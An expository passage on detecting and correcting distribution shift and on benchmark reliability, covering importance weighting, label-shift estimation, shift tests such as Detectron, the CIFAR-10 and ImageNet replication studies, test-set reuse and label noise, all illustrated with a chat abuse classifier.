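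In one of their simulations, they fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points on a curve. The labelled inputs clustered around 1 and the future inputs around 2, where there were few labelled points. The fitting method had a setting that ran from 0 (no weighting) to 1 (full weighting). The mean squared error on future inputs was 0.356 when they chose the setting by ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 when they chose it by weighted cross-validation. The best possible choices would have given 0.069. The results were similar, with slightly larger errors, when they estimated the weights from 100 unlabelled inputs.

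### A classifier that tells the two datasets apart

Estimating p(x) and q(x) separately is feasible when the input is a single number, as in that simulation, but not when it is a chat message, because almost every message is unique. The usual solution is to train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to predict whether an input comes from the labelled data or the pool.

Suppose the team mixes equal numbers of labelled and pool messages, and the domain classifier gives a message a score of 0.8 for "pool". If the scores are well calibrated, four out of five messages like this one come from the pool and one comes from the labelled data. Such messages are therefore four times as common in the pool, and the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the two samples differ in size, the weight for a score s is

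w(x) = s/(1 − s) × (number of labelled inputs)/(number of pool inputs)

With 1,000 labelled messages and 10,000 from the pool, a score of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.4. A message equally common in both populations would score 0.91, so one that scores 0.8 is less common in the pool than in the labelled data.

The same classifier can also test for shift. The team takes 1,000 messages from each source, trains the domain classifier on half of the 2,000 and applies it to the other half. If the two populations are the same, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy on the 1,000 test messages will fall between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. An accuracy of 58% would be strong evidence of a shift. If the classifier separates the samples almost perfectly, the evidence of a shift is overwhelming, but weighting cannot help much because hardly any labelled messages resemble the pool.

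*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) still estimates weights in this way, and traces the idea to papers from 1998 and 2007. Critics objected in 2018 that there was no proof the weights were right. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) partly answers this objection. If the domain classifier's average penalty is close to the lowest possible, its scores correspond to a pair of populations close to the real ones, and the resulting weights are usable once the analyst cuts off the largest.

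### The cost of large weights

Large weights can let a few examples decide the whole result. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example with long and short messages, it is 1,000²/1,562.5 = 640. The weighted accuracy of 87.5% therefore has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, compared with 1.7 points for the original 92%.

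If short messages made up only 1% of the test split but still half of the pool, the ten short messages would each have a weight of 50 and the 990 long ones a weight of about 0.5. The effective sample size would be only 40, and one mistake on a short message would lower the estimated accuracy by five points.

Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias. A cap of 10 raises the effective sample size from 40 to about 290, but the short messages then count for a sixth of the total instead of half. Another option, which Shimodaira proposed for fitting models, is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) limits the weights as they are estimated, by penalising a domain classifier for relying too strongly on any feature.

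*Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2017) points out that known error guarantees for importance weighting hold only if the average squared weight is finite. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the research still assumes that the weights have an upper limit or are known exactly.

### Correcting for a change in class frequencies

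Label shift needs a different correction, because it changes the chance of each label for a given input. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, gave the example of case-control studies, in which researchers include many more patients with a disease than a random sample would. A classifier trained on such data overestimates the probability of disease in the general population.

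If the new class frequencies are known, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Suppose the chat classifier learned from data with 20% abuse (odds of 1 to 4) and now receives traffic with 4% abuse (odds of 1 to 24). The odds are six times lower, so the predicted odds for each message must be divided by six. A message with a predicted probability of 0.6 has odds of 1.5, which become 0.25, or a probability of 0.2. To flag only messages with a corrected probability above 0.5, the team should now flag those whose original probability was above 0.857.

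Saerens and colleagues also estimated the new frequencies from unlabelled inputs. Their procedure starts with the old frequencies, corrects every probability in the pool, and takes the average corrected probability of abuse as the new estimate of the abusive share. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate stops changing. In their experiments with a neural network, the procedure estimated the class frequencies better than the standard method, which uses the classifier's error rates. When the frequencies had changed, the adjusted classifier was always more accurate than the original.

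The standard method is simpler, and it does not need calibrated probabilities. The chat classifier has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% on the test split. Under label shift both rates stay the same, because the messages within each class look as before. If a share a of the pool is abusive, the share of messages the classifier flags is therefore

0.80a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.75a

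Suppose the classifier flags 8% of the pool. Then the abusive share is a = (0.08 − 0.05)/0.75 = 4%, and accuracy is 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.95 = 94.4%. Flagged abusive messages make up 3.2% of the pool and flagged non-abusive messages make up 4.8%, so precision falls from 80% to 40%.

These figures depend on estimates, including a false alarm rate measured on 800 harmless messages, which has a margin of error of 1.5 points. If the true rate were 6.5%, the abusive share would be 2% and precision 20%; if it were 3.5%, they would be 5.9% and 59%. Labelling more harmless messages from the source population would narrow this range, but enlarging the pool would not help much.

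Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended the calculation to any number of classes. With ten classes there are ten equations, one for the share of inputs that the classifier puts in each class, and ten unknown class frequencies. The equations come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier assigns members of each class to every class. The method needs three conditions:

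- Inputs within each class look as before.
- Every class in the target population has examples in the labelled data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, meaning that the equations have exactly one solution. With two classes, this means only that the catch rate and the false alarm rate differ.

The classifier can therefore be biased or inaccurate, although a better one gives more precise estimates. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimates approach the true frequencies as the labelled data and the pool grow. Sampling error can make the estimated frequency of a rare class negative. The chat team, for example, would get −1.3% if the classifier flagged 4% of the pool. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining a classifier on the weighted examples. They also recommend correcting only after a test has found a shift, because correcting when there is no shift can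 make the classifier worse.

### The same flag rate under two assumptions

Covariate shift and label shift lead to different conclusions from the same pool. The simplest correction for covariate shift weights the test messages only by whether the classifier flagged them. Flagged messages fell from 20% to 8%, so each gets a weight of 0.08/0.2 = 0.4, and each of the others gets 0.92/0.8 = 1.15. This assumes a flagged message is as likely to be abusive as before.

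| Assumption | Abusive share | Accuracy | Precision | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, with weights based on the flag | 11% | 93.8% | 80% | 58% |
| Label shift | 4% | 94.4% | 40% | 80% |

The two accuracies are close, but a moderator planning a review of the flagged messages would expect twice as many of them to be abusive under covariate shift. Lipton and colleagues use the example of coughing patients to show the danger of choosing the wrong assumption. During a pneumonia epidemic, a larger share of coughing patients have pneumonia, so a correction that holds this share constant will underestimate the number of cases.

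The label-shift assumption also fails if the abusive messages themselves change. In the earlier case of coded spellings, where 20% of the pool was abusive, the formula would estimate an abusive share of 1%. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption by dividing each class into hidden subclasses, such as threats and insults, and letting the frequency of each subclass change. The method can account for a rise in threats relative to insults, but not for a kind of abuse that was absent from the labelled data.

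Lipton and colleagues suggested a partial check for label shift. In the example with 4% abuse, the team gives each abusive test message a weight of 0.04/0.20 = 0.2 and each harmless one a weight of 0.96/0.80 = 1.2, then compares the weighted messages with the pool. If they still differ by more than chance would explain, the shift is not label shift alone. A match does not prove label shift, because unlabelled data is not in general enough to identify the kind of shift.

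### Which tests detect a shift soonest

Statisticians have long had reliable tests of whether two samples of a single variable come from the same population. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the share of each sample that falls below each possible value and measures the largest gap between the two shares. Such tests work much less well on images or text, where each input consists of thousands of numbers.

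Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways around this problem. Their pipeline reduces each input to a few numbers and runs a two-sample test on those. To reduce the images, they tried standard compression methods, a domain classifier and the label classifier itself, from which they kept either the predicted class or all the class probabilities. They either ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number or compared all the numbers at once with a joint test, maximum mean discrepancy. When they ran ten separate tests, each had to meet a threshold ten times as strict, so that the overall false alarm rate stayed at or below 5%.

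They used two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). They left the labelled data unchanged and altered the test images by adding noise, rotating and shifting them, removing images of one class, or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images, or of one class when they removed images. The table gives the share of all these simulated shifts that some of the methods detected, for different numbers of new images.

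| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label classifier's probabilities, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Compressed images (untrained neural network), joint test | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Label classifier's predicted class | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Accuracy of a domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

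The best combination overall was separate tests on the label classifier's probabilities, which a team with a working classifier already has. The idea came from Lipton and colleagues, who had proved that, under their three conditions, the class frequencies change exactly when the frequencies of the predicted classes do. *Failing Loudly* found that tests on the probabilities also detect many shifts that break those conditions. The domain classifier did badly on small samples, partly because it must use half of the new images for training.

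The number of images the best method needed depended mainly on the size of the shift. The method detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images, 57% of medium ones with 500, and 54% of small ones with 10,000. Even with 10,000 images, it detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time, not far above the false alarm rate.

Any reduction of the input can hide a shift, because different inputs can give the same output. If the classifier gives coded abuse the same probabilities as ordinary harmless messages, a test on those probabilities cannot detect it, however large the pool is. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that someone could construct such cases, but expected them to be rare when nobody is trying to evade detection. The problem is serious for abuse detection because abusers do try to evade it.

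### Whether the shift does any harm

A test can also detect a shift that does not reduce accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, with angles from 0° to 175° as the labelled data and angles from 180° to 355° as the new data. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new data. They even found a significant difference between the original training and test splits of MNIST, largely because the sixes in the training split lean slightly to the right, and this difference was also harmless. With a large enough pool, a good test will detect almost any difference, so detecting one does not by itself show whether accuracy has fallen.

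One proposed check is to have people label the inputs that the domain classifier is most confident come from the new data, then measure the original classifier's accuracy on them. In experiments, this correctly separated harmful from harmless shifts with one label for every 100 to 1,000 inputs. Accuracy on these extreme examples works as a warning, but it may be much lower than accuracy on the whole pool when only a tenth of the inputs have changed.

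Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, instead looked for harmful shifts without new labels. Their test, Detectron, uses disagreement between classifiers, but it trains the classifiers to disagree. For a pool of 50 messages, it works as follows:

1. It trains a new classifier of the same type on the original training data, with an extra reward for contradicting the existing classifier on the 50 messages. The reward for each contradiction is 1/51 of the reward for getting a training example right, so contradicting all 50 is worth less than one training example.
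2. It removes the messages on which the two classifiers now disagree and trains another classifier to contradict the existing one on the rest. It repeats this up to a limit of five classifiers, and records the share of the 50 messages on which at least one of them disagreed.
3. It does the same with 50 held-out messages from the source population, 100 times over, to learn how much disagreement is normal.
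4. It raises an alarm if the disagreement on the pool is higher than in 95% of those runs.

If the training data determine how to classify an input, a new classifier cannot label it differently from the old one without also making mistakes on the training data. It can do so without such mistakes when the input is unlike anything in the training data, which then provide little evidence for the old classifier's label. A shift to new camera angles that the classifier handles well should therefore not raise an alarm.

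Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three real shifts that lowered accuracy. On microscope slides of possible tumours from different hospitals, the version based on disagreement detected the shift in 97% of trials with ten slides, while the best of seven other methods detected it in 42%. On heart disease records from different health systems, a variant that measures how evenly the classifiers' predictions are spread detected the shift in 45% of trials with ten patients, against 15% for the best alternative. With 50 patients, it detected the shift in every trial, but a domain classifier did so in 98%. On newer photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, Detectron was barely better than the alternatives with ten images (37% against 33%) and clearly better with 50 (92% against 74%).

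Because all three shifts were harmful, these detection rates do not measure how often Detectron would raise no alarm for a harmless one. An alarm shows that classifiers that fit the training data can disagree on the new inputs, but the original classifier may still be answering correctly. Detectron can also miss a harmful shift. For example, coded abuse might resemble harmless training messages so closely that no classifier trained on them would contradict the wrong answers. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) nevertheless uses Detectron because it needs little tuning and does best with fewer than 100 inputs.

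### Separating the kinds of shift with a few labels

How a team should respond to a harmful shift depends on the kind of shift. Weighting by inputs suits covariate shift, and adjusting the class frequencies suits label shift. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) introduced DetectShift, which tests for each kind of change but needs some labels from the target population.

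It measures each change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The total change in inputs and labels together splits in two ways:

total = change in inputs + change in labels given the input
total = change in labels + change in inputs given the label

Domain classifiers estimate the total change in inputs and labels together, as well as the change in inputs or labels alone. Subtracting either change alone from the total gives the conditional change. To test whether a change could be due to chance, DetectShift usually shuffles the record of which dataset each example came from and recalculates the measure. For a change in labels given the input, it instead draws artificial labels from a model of how labels depend on inputs, fitted to a random part of the two datasets combined.

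In the label-shift example, where abuse fell from 20% to 4%, the total change is 0.111 if the team treats the classifier's flag as the only input. Splitting this total into a change in labels and a change in inputs given the label attributes all of it to the labels. Splitting it into a change in inputs and a change in labels given the input attributes about 0.055 to each. A pure label shift therefore also appears as a change in the inputs and in the probability of abuse given the flag. Maia Polo and colleagues found this pattern when they altered only the class frequencies in datasets of images and product reviews. DetectShift detected every kind of change except a change in the inputs within each class.

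Maia Polo and colleagues also applied it to credit records of Brazilian consumers from August 2019 to May 2020, where the label was whether a person would fall at least 30 days behind on a debt in the next three months. The inputs drifted steadily from the start. From February 2020, whose labels covered the first months of the pandemic, a growing part of the total shift came from the labels. The researchers suspected that measures such as longer payment periods and lower interest rates were responsible. A test on the inputs alone could not have detected the change in the labels, and in February a lender would have had to wait three months for those labels.

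### Population change and faulty data

All of these methods treat the recorded inputs as accurate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) examines shifts caused by a fault in the software that prepares the data. Its main example is a classifier that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. If customers listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them will cancel. Recorded activity falls in the same way if the software fails to match customers to their listening records and fills in zeros, but those customers are no more likely to cancel than before.

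Importance weighting treats both cases as a change in the customers. It gives more weight to labelled customers with zero activity, who really had stopped listening and often did cancel. Leest and colleagues measured the error in its estimate of the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate on a scale from 0 to 1. When customers had changed their behaviour, the weighted estimate was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming the score had not changed. When the matching had failed, weighting was less accurate than assuming no change, with errors of 0.16 and 0.09 respectively.

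Their own method uses the records that data systems keep, such as whether a match succeeded or how old a stored figure is. It reproduces the fault on labelled data from before the shift, for example by blanking out the same share of customers' ages. It then weights those data to match the current customers, using only the columns that the fault did not affect. Across 12 public datasets with simulated missing values, its F1 estimates were off by an average of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. Assuming no change gave better F1 estimates, however, on a set of loan records with missing values.

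Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, gave the method a list of those present. Its errors grew when they left some faults off the list. In a simulated 12 weeks at the streaming service, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its harm. In one week the software failed to match many customers to their profiles, but repairing this would have helped little, while repairing a smaller fault in the payment data would have helped most. Two weeks later, the F1 score fell sharply as the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled, and the method missed the drop. The score would have fallen even without the simulated faults, and Leest and colleagues could not establish why.

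## Fresh test sets for old benchmarks, 2019–2021

The tests and corrections for distribution shift start from a score on held-out data. On a public benchmark that score may be too high, because researchers reuse the same test split for years. By 2019 they had done this with two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, and most papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, which researchers also use to design and tune their classifiers.

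In theory, reusing a test split can badly inflate scores. Suppose a test split has 10,000 examples in two equally common classes, and an analyst submits 1,000 classifiers that guess at random. Each scores close to 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below by chance. The analyst reverses the answers of those below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote scores about 60% on the test split and 50% on any other data. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) state that, for two classes, the worst-case inflation after k submissions on n examples is proportional to √(k/n). They proved that this inflation shrinks as the number of classes grows.

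Researchers do not normally attack their own benchmarks, so the theory could not show how inflated the published scores were. Measuring the inflation required new test images.

### Copying two test sets

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) described a first new test set for CIFAR-10. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues extended the experiment to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They repeated the original collection process as closely as they could and ran no classifier on either new set until that set was finished.

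CIFAR-10 came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures organized by search keyword. Recht and colleagues looked up the keyword of every CIFAR-10 image and listed the 25 most common keywords for each class. The mix of keywords matters; for example, the most common kind of "airplane" in CIFAR-10 is a stealth bomber. One researcher picked about 9,000 unused pictures under these keywords, following the original instructions to the student labellers, and another removed the unclear ones. They then drew 2,000 of the remaining images to match the original mix of keywords.

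For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues downloaded 208,145 candidate images from the photo site Flickr, mostly from the year after the original collection ended. At least ten paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each candidate in a grid of 48 images and selected the images that showed a given class. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original validation images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for both sets. They then drew ten new images per class, 10,000 in all, with roughly the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals.

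"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) reports the accuracy of 34 classifiers on a new test set for CIFAR-10 and more than 60 on a new test set for ImageNet. Every classifier did worse on the new images than on the original test set, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
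| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10: weakest (random features) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 34 | 34 |
| ImageNet: best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The order hardly changed. No CIFAR-10 classifier moved by more than four places.

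### Why overfitting was an unlikely cause

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts: chance in drawing the new images, overfitting to the old ones, and a difference between the two populations. Chance accounts for about one percentage point either way on 10,000 images. Telling the other two apart requires comparing a series of classifiers. Later classifiers followed more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so if tuning had produced their gains over earlier ones, those gains should shrink on new images.

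Gains in accuracy on the original test sets corresponded to larger gains on the new ones, and the most heavily tuned classifiers lost the least accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy is roughly 1.69 times the original, minus 72.7 percentage points, so an improvement from 93% to 98% on the original test set corresponds to one from 84.5% to 92.9% on the new one. On ImageNet, each percentage point gained on the original test set corresponds to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one.

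This does not exclude overfitting that lowers every classifier's accuracy by the same amount. Ruling out such overfitting requires a second test set from exactly the same source, and Recht and colleagues recommended that future benchmarks keep one hidden for several years. The competition site Kaggle has such data. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that used fresh test sets with the same distribution and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

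The usual checks did not detect the drop. When Recht and colleagues cross-validated a CIFAR-10 network on the original data, it scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on every split, against 84.9% on the new images. They also trained a domain classifier on 3,200 images to tell the old test set from the new one, and its best accuracy was 53.1%, within the range of chance. A team relying on that test would have found no shift, although the label classifiers made about twice as many mistakes on the new images. The new images were not harder for people. Nine graduate students labelled the 5% of images in each set that were hardest for the classifiers, and on average scored 0.8 points higher on the new ones.

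The best clue came from selection frequency, the share of workers who selected an image. Recht and colleagues built two other ImageNet test sets from the same candidates, favouring images with higher selection frequencies.

| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only images with 0.7 or more | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
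| Ten most selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three test sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, but accuracy varies by 14 points between them. Recht and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had trouble with slightly harder images. This was puzzling, because the matched set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the original images, and so should not have been harder.

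### A bias in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet accuracy drop to the way the new images were matched to the originals by selection frequency. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate, and images with the same estimate can have different true frequencies on average if they come from different collections.

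Suppose images are either clear, so that 90% of workers would select them, or doubtful, so that 60% would. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images, so suppose also that 80% of the originals are clear, compared with 20% of the raw Flickr pool. A clear image has a 19% chance of being selected by exactly eight of ten workers, and a doubtful one has a 12% chance. Among the originals with eight votes, therefore, 86% are clear and the average true selection frequency is 86%. Among the Flickr images with eight votes, only 29% are clear and the average is 69%, so matching images by vote count pairs easier originals with harder Flickr images.

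The existing votes cannot show this, because the researchers used them to choose the images. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping the ones that land heads every time. These coins have the same record as coins that always land heads, and only new flips can tell them apart.

So they collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Different rules for recruiting workers probably raised both figures, but the new images, which had previously scored two points higher than the originals, now scored nearly five points lower. Recht and colleagues' own votes showed the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noisier votes let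 in more doubtful images.

They then reweighted the new images to match the originals' selection frequencies, much as importance weighting does. Using the raw 40 votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, and statistically modelling the remaining noise in the votes cut it to 3.6, with a margin of 1.5. The slope between old and new accuracy fell from 1.13 to 1.01. Gains on the old test set therefore still carried over in full to the new one, but there was no longer evidence that they were larger there.

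Engstrom and colleagues could not say what caused the remaining 3.6 points. Possible causes include overfitting and the fact that the original images had passed two rounds of human judgement, years apart, while the new ones had passed only one. The correction also does not apply to CIFAR-10, where the researchers did not match on votes.

The chat team could easily make the same mistake by refreshing its test split with messages from the pool that three raters had scored like the old test messages. The new split would look matched but could still be harder.

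### Test-set reuse since 2019

Researchers have proposed several competing explanations for why years of test set reuse did so little harm. One is that they respond only to clear improvements on the previous best score. Blum and Hardt had based an algorithm for competition leaderboards on this rule in 2015, and Recht and colleagues suggested that the field follows it unintentionally. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes another explanation, that classifiers tend to make similar mistakes. If two classifiers are each right on 90% of 10,000 images and make independent mistakes, luck typically moves the gap between their scores by 0.42 percentage points. If they differ on only 5% of the images, luck moves the gap by 0.22 points, so the better one is more likely to score higher.

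*Rip van Winkle's Razor* counts the bits needed to describe a classifier to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. Few classifiers have short descriptions, which limits how far test accuracy can exceed true accuracy, however many versions the researchers tried. For a 500-bit description and 50,000 test images, the standard bound on this gap is about six percentage points. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the idea of compression to AI agents that do machine-learning research.

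Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) made the most direct measurement in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random settings (learning rate, random seed and so on), then compared the setting with the best validation score against the one with the best test score. Choosing the setting by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with only 2,767 examples in all. When every model was tuned on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one pair of near-equal models swapped places on each of the other two. When only one model was, it overtook a higher-ranked rival in 18 of 40 cases.

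These were random settings, tried independently. Someone could overfit more by studying each score before choosing the next setting, or by using a leaderboard that reveals more information. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers leaderboards that track several criteria. Over a range of conditions, the test set size needed for safe reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Attacks on four language-model benchmarks made the best score unreliable and could put the wrong system first, even though the attacker saw only new records or results that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. Limiting feedback to clear improvements therefore gives less protection than it seemed to.

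AI agents that rewrite themselves and keep whatever raises their benchmark score are a practical case of this. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), one existing method adopted 71 changes that were not real improvements, even with 10,000 evaluation examples. A very cautious method adopted few changes and gained 2.35 points with 2,000 examples, while a new procedure that statistically controls reuse of the evaluation examples gained 7.02.

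### Leakage between splits

A test score can also be too high because of leakage, where the training split contains the answers to the test. Near-duplicates are its most common form in image data. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, had near-duplicates in the training set. Recht and colleagues put the CIFAR-10 figure at 8%, counting pictures of the same object in the same pose even if the zoom, colour or position differed slightly.

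Most classifiers got 99% to 100% of the near-duplicate images right. These images make up 8% of the test set, so a classifier with 93% accuracy overall gets about 92.4% of the rest right, since 0.92 × 92.4 + 0.08 × 100 ≈ 93. Near-duplicates therefore account for 0.6 points of a drop of eight or nine. The inflation equals the share of duplicates times the error rate on the other images, so it is larger on hard tasks, reaching 2.5 points with 10% duplicates and a 25% error rate. It also favours large models, which can memorise more.

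Training on huge web collections makes overlap with test images harder to avoid, but the effect can still be small. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) removed fewer than 50,000 near-duplicates of test images from a training set of about 300 million and found that duplicates barely affected its results. The chat team has more reason to worry, because spammers send the same message thousands of times. It should put all copies of a message, and all messages by one author, into the same split.

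### Accuracy on the line

The regular relation between old and new scores also held far beyond copied test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They scored each one on held-out data from the source population and on data from a shifted one, then plotted the two accuracies against each other on a probit scale. This scale converts an accuracy to the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

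On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.995 for 1,060 classifiers on the new CIFAR-10 images and 0.996 for 219 on the new ImageNet images. It was 0.984 for 162 satellite-photograph classifiers trained on images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018 of the worst-scoring world region. More training data, longer training or different settings moved a classifier along the line but not off it.

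Recht and colleagues had sketched how such a line could arise. Give every image a difficulty and every classifier a skill, and let the chance of a right answer depend on skill minus difficulty. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier's accuracy on the probit scale is

(skill − μ)/√(σ² + 1)

This is a linear function of skill on every test set, so plotting classifiers' scores on one test set against their scores on another also gives a straight line. The sketch assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers.

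A line fitted to classifiers' accuracies on the original and new test sets can be used to predict another classifier's accuracy on the new one. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues fitted such a line to probit-transformed accuracies for one version of the new CIFAR-10 test set, with a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216. A classifier with 95% accuracy on the original test set has a probit score of 1.645, so its predicted score on the new one is 1.17, or about 88% accuracy. Fitting the line requires labels from the target population, but it can then be used to predict a new classifier's accuracy there without scoring that classifier on the labelled data. The paper also found that agreement rates between neural networks often follow nearly the same line.

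### Where the line breaks

The clearest failure is Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images in which classifiers look for breast cancer that has spread. The shifted data come from a hospital that is absent from the training data and uses different staining and imaging methods. Classifiers with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. Baek and colleagues measured an R² of 0.263.

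Miller and colleagues suspected that the dataset holds far fewer independent examples than its size suggests, because images from the same slide or hospital are so alike. When they imitated this in CIFAR-10 by filling the data with altered copies of a few images, the scores scattered more, especially when the copies were in the test set.

The line also fit poorly when the CIFAR-10 images had random noise added, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, the R² rose to 0.93. This is consistent with a theorem that Miller and colleagues proved for a simplified case, in which each class is a cloud of points, the classifier is linear and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. The line appears if the clouds keep their shape, but it can disappear if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. Abusers choose the shift in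 this way when they look for spellings that get past a filter, so the chat team has little reason to expect a line.

Pretraining on other data can also move a classifier off the line. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, classifiers pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained only on the wildlife images. The classifiers trained only on wildlife images fit their own line loosely (R² = 0.536).

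Later studies have found more cases where the two accuracies follow a line, and more exceptions. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found them correlated when image conditions changed gradually, and attributed the robustness of larger models to their higher ordinary accuracy. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data, also plots F1 scores because accuracy can be too insensitive when a shift comes with unequal class frequencies.

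The slope can even turn negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with many features irrelevant to the class, are enough to cause this. To reproduce a wrong label, a classifier has to rely on irrelevant features, and it then makes mistakes when those features change. The classifier with the best score on the test split can then be the worst choice for the target population.

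## Finding wrong labels in the splits, 2019–2026

Wrong labels in the training split can mislead a classifier, and wrong labels in the test split distort its score. Suppose a classifier with two classes is wrong on 5% of inputs, and annotators gave the wrong label to a random 3% of the test examples. The classifier loses a mark when it is wrong and the label is right (0.05 × 0.97 = 4.85%), and also when it is right and the label is wrong (0.95 × 0.03 = 2.85%). Its measured error is therefore 7.7%. In general, a true error e and a share n of wrong labels produce a measured error of

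e + n − 2en

On average, random mistakes like these shrink the gap between any two classifiers by a fraction 2n, here 6%, but do not reverse their ranking. The damage is greater when one class is rare. If only ten of 1,000 random messages are abusive, a 3% error rate also labels about 30 harmless ones as abusive. Measured against those labels, a perfect classifier would appear to catch only a quarter of the abuse.

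### Errors in one split and errors in all of them

If only the training labels are wrong, the classifier may learn the mistakes and score lower on the correct test labels. If only the test labels are wrong, the classifier is more accurate than its score indicates. In both cases, the disappointing score may lead someone to investigate.

A faulty guideline leaves no such sign. Suppose the chat team told its annotators to treat insults between friends as harmless, and they applied this to any insult with a joking tone. The classifier learns to let such messages through and scores well on all three splits, because the splits are random parts of one dataset and their labels contain the same mistake. Comparing the splits therefore cannot expose it.

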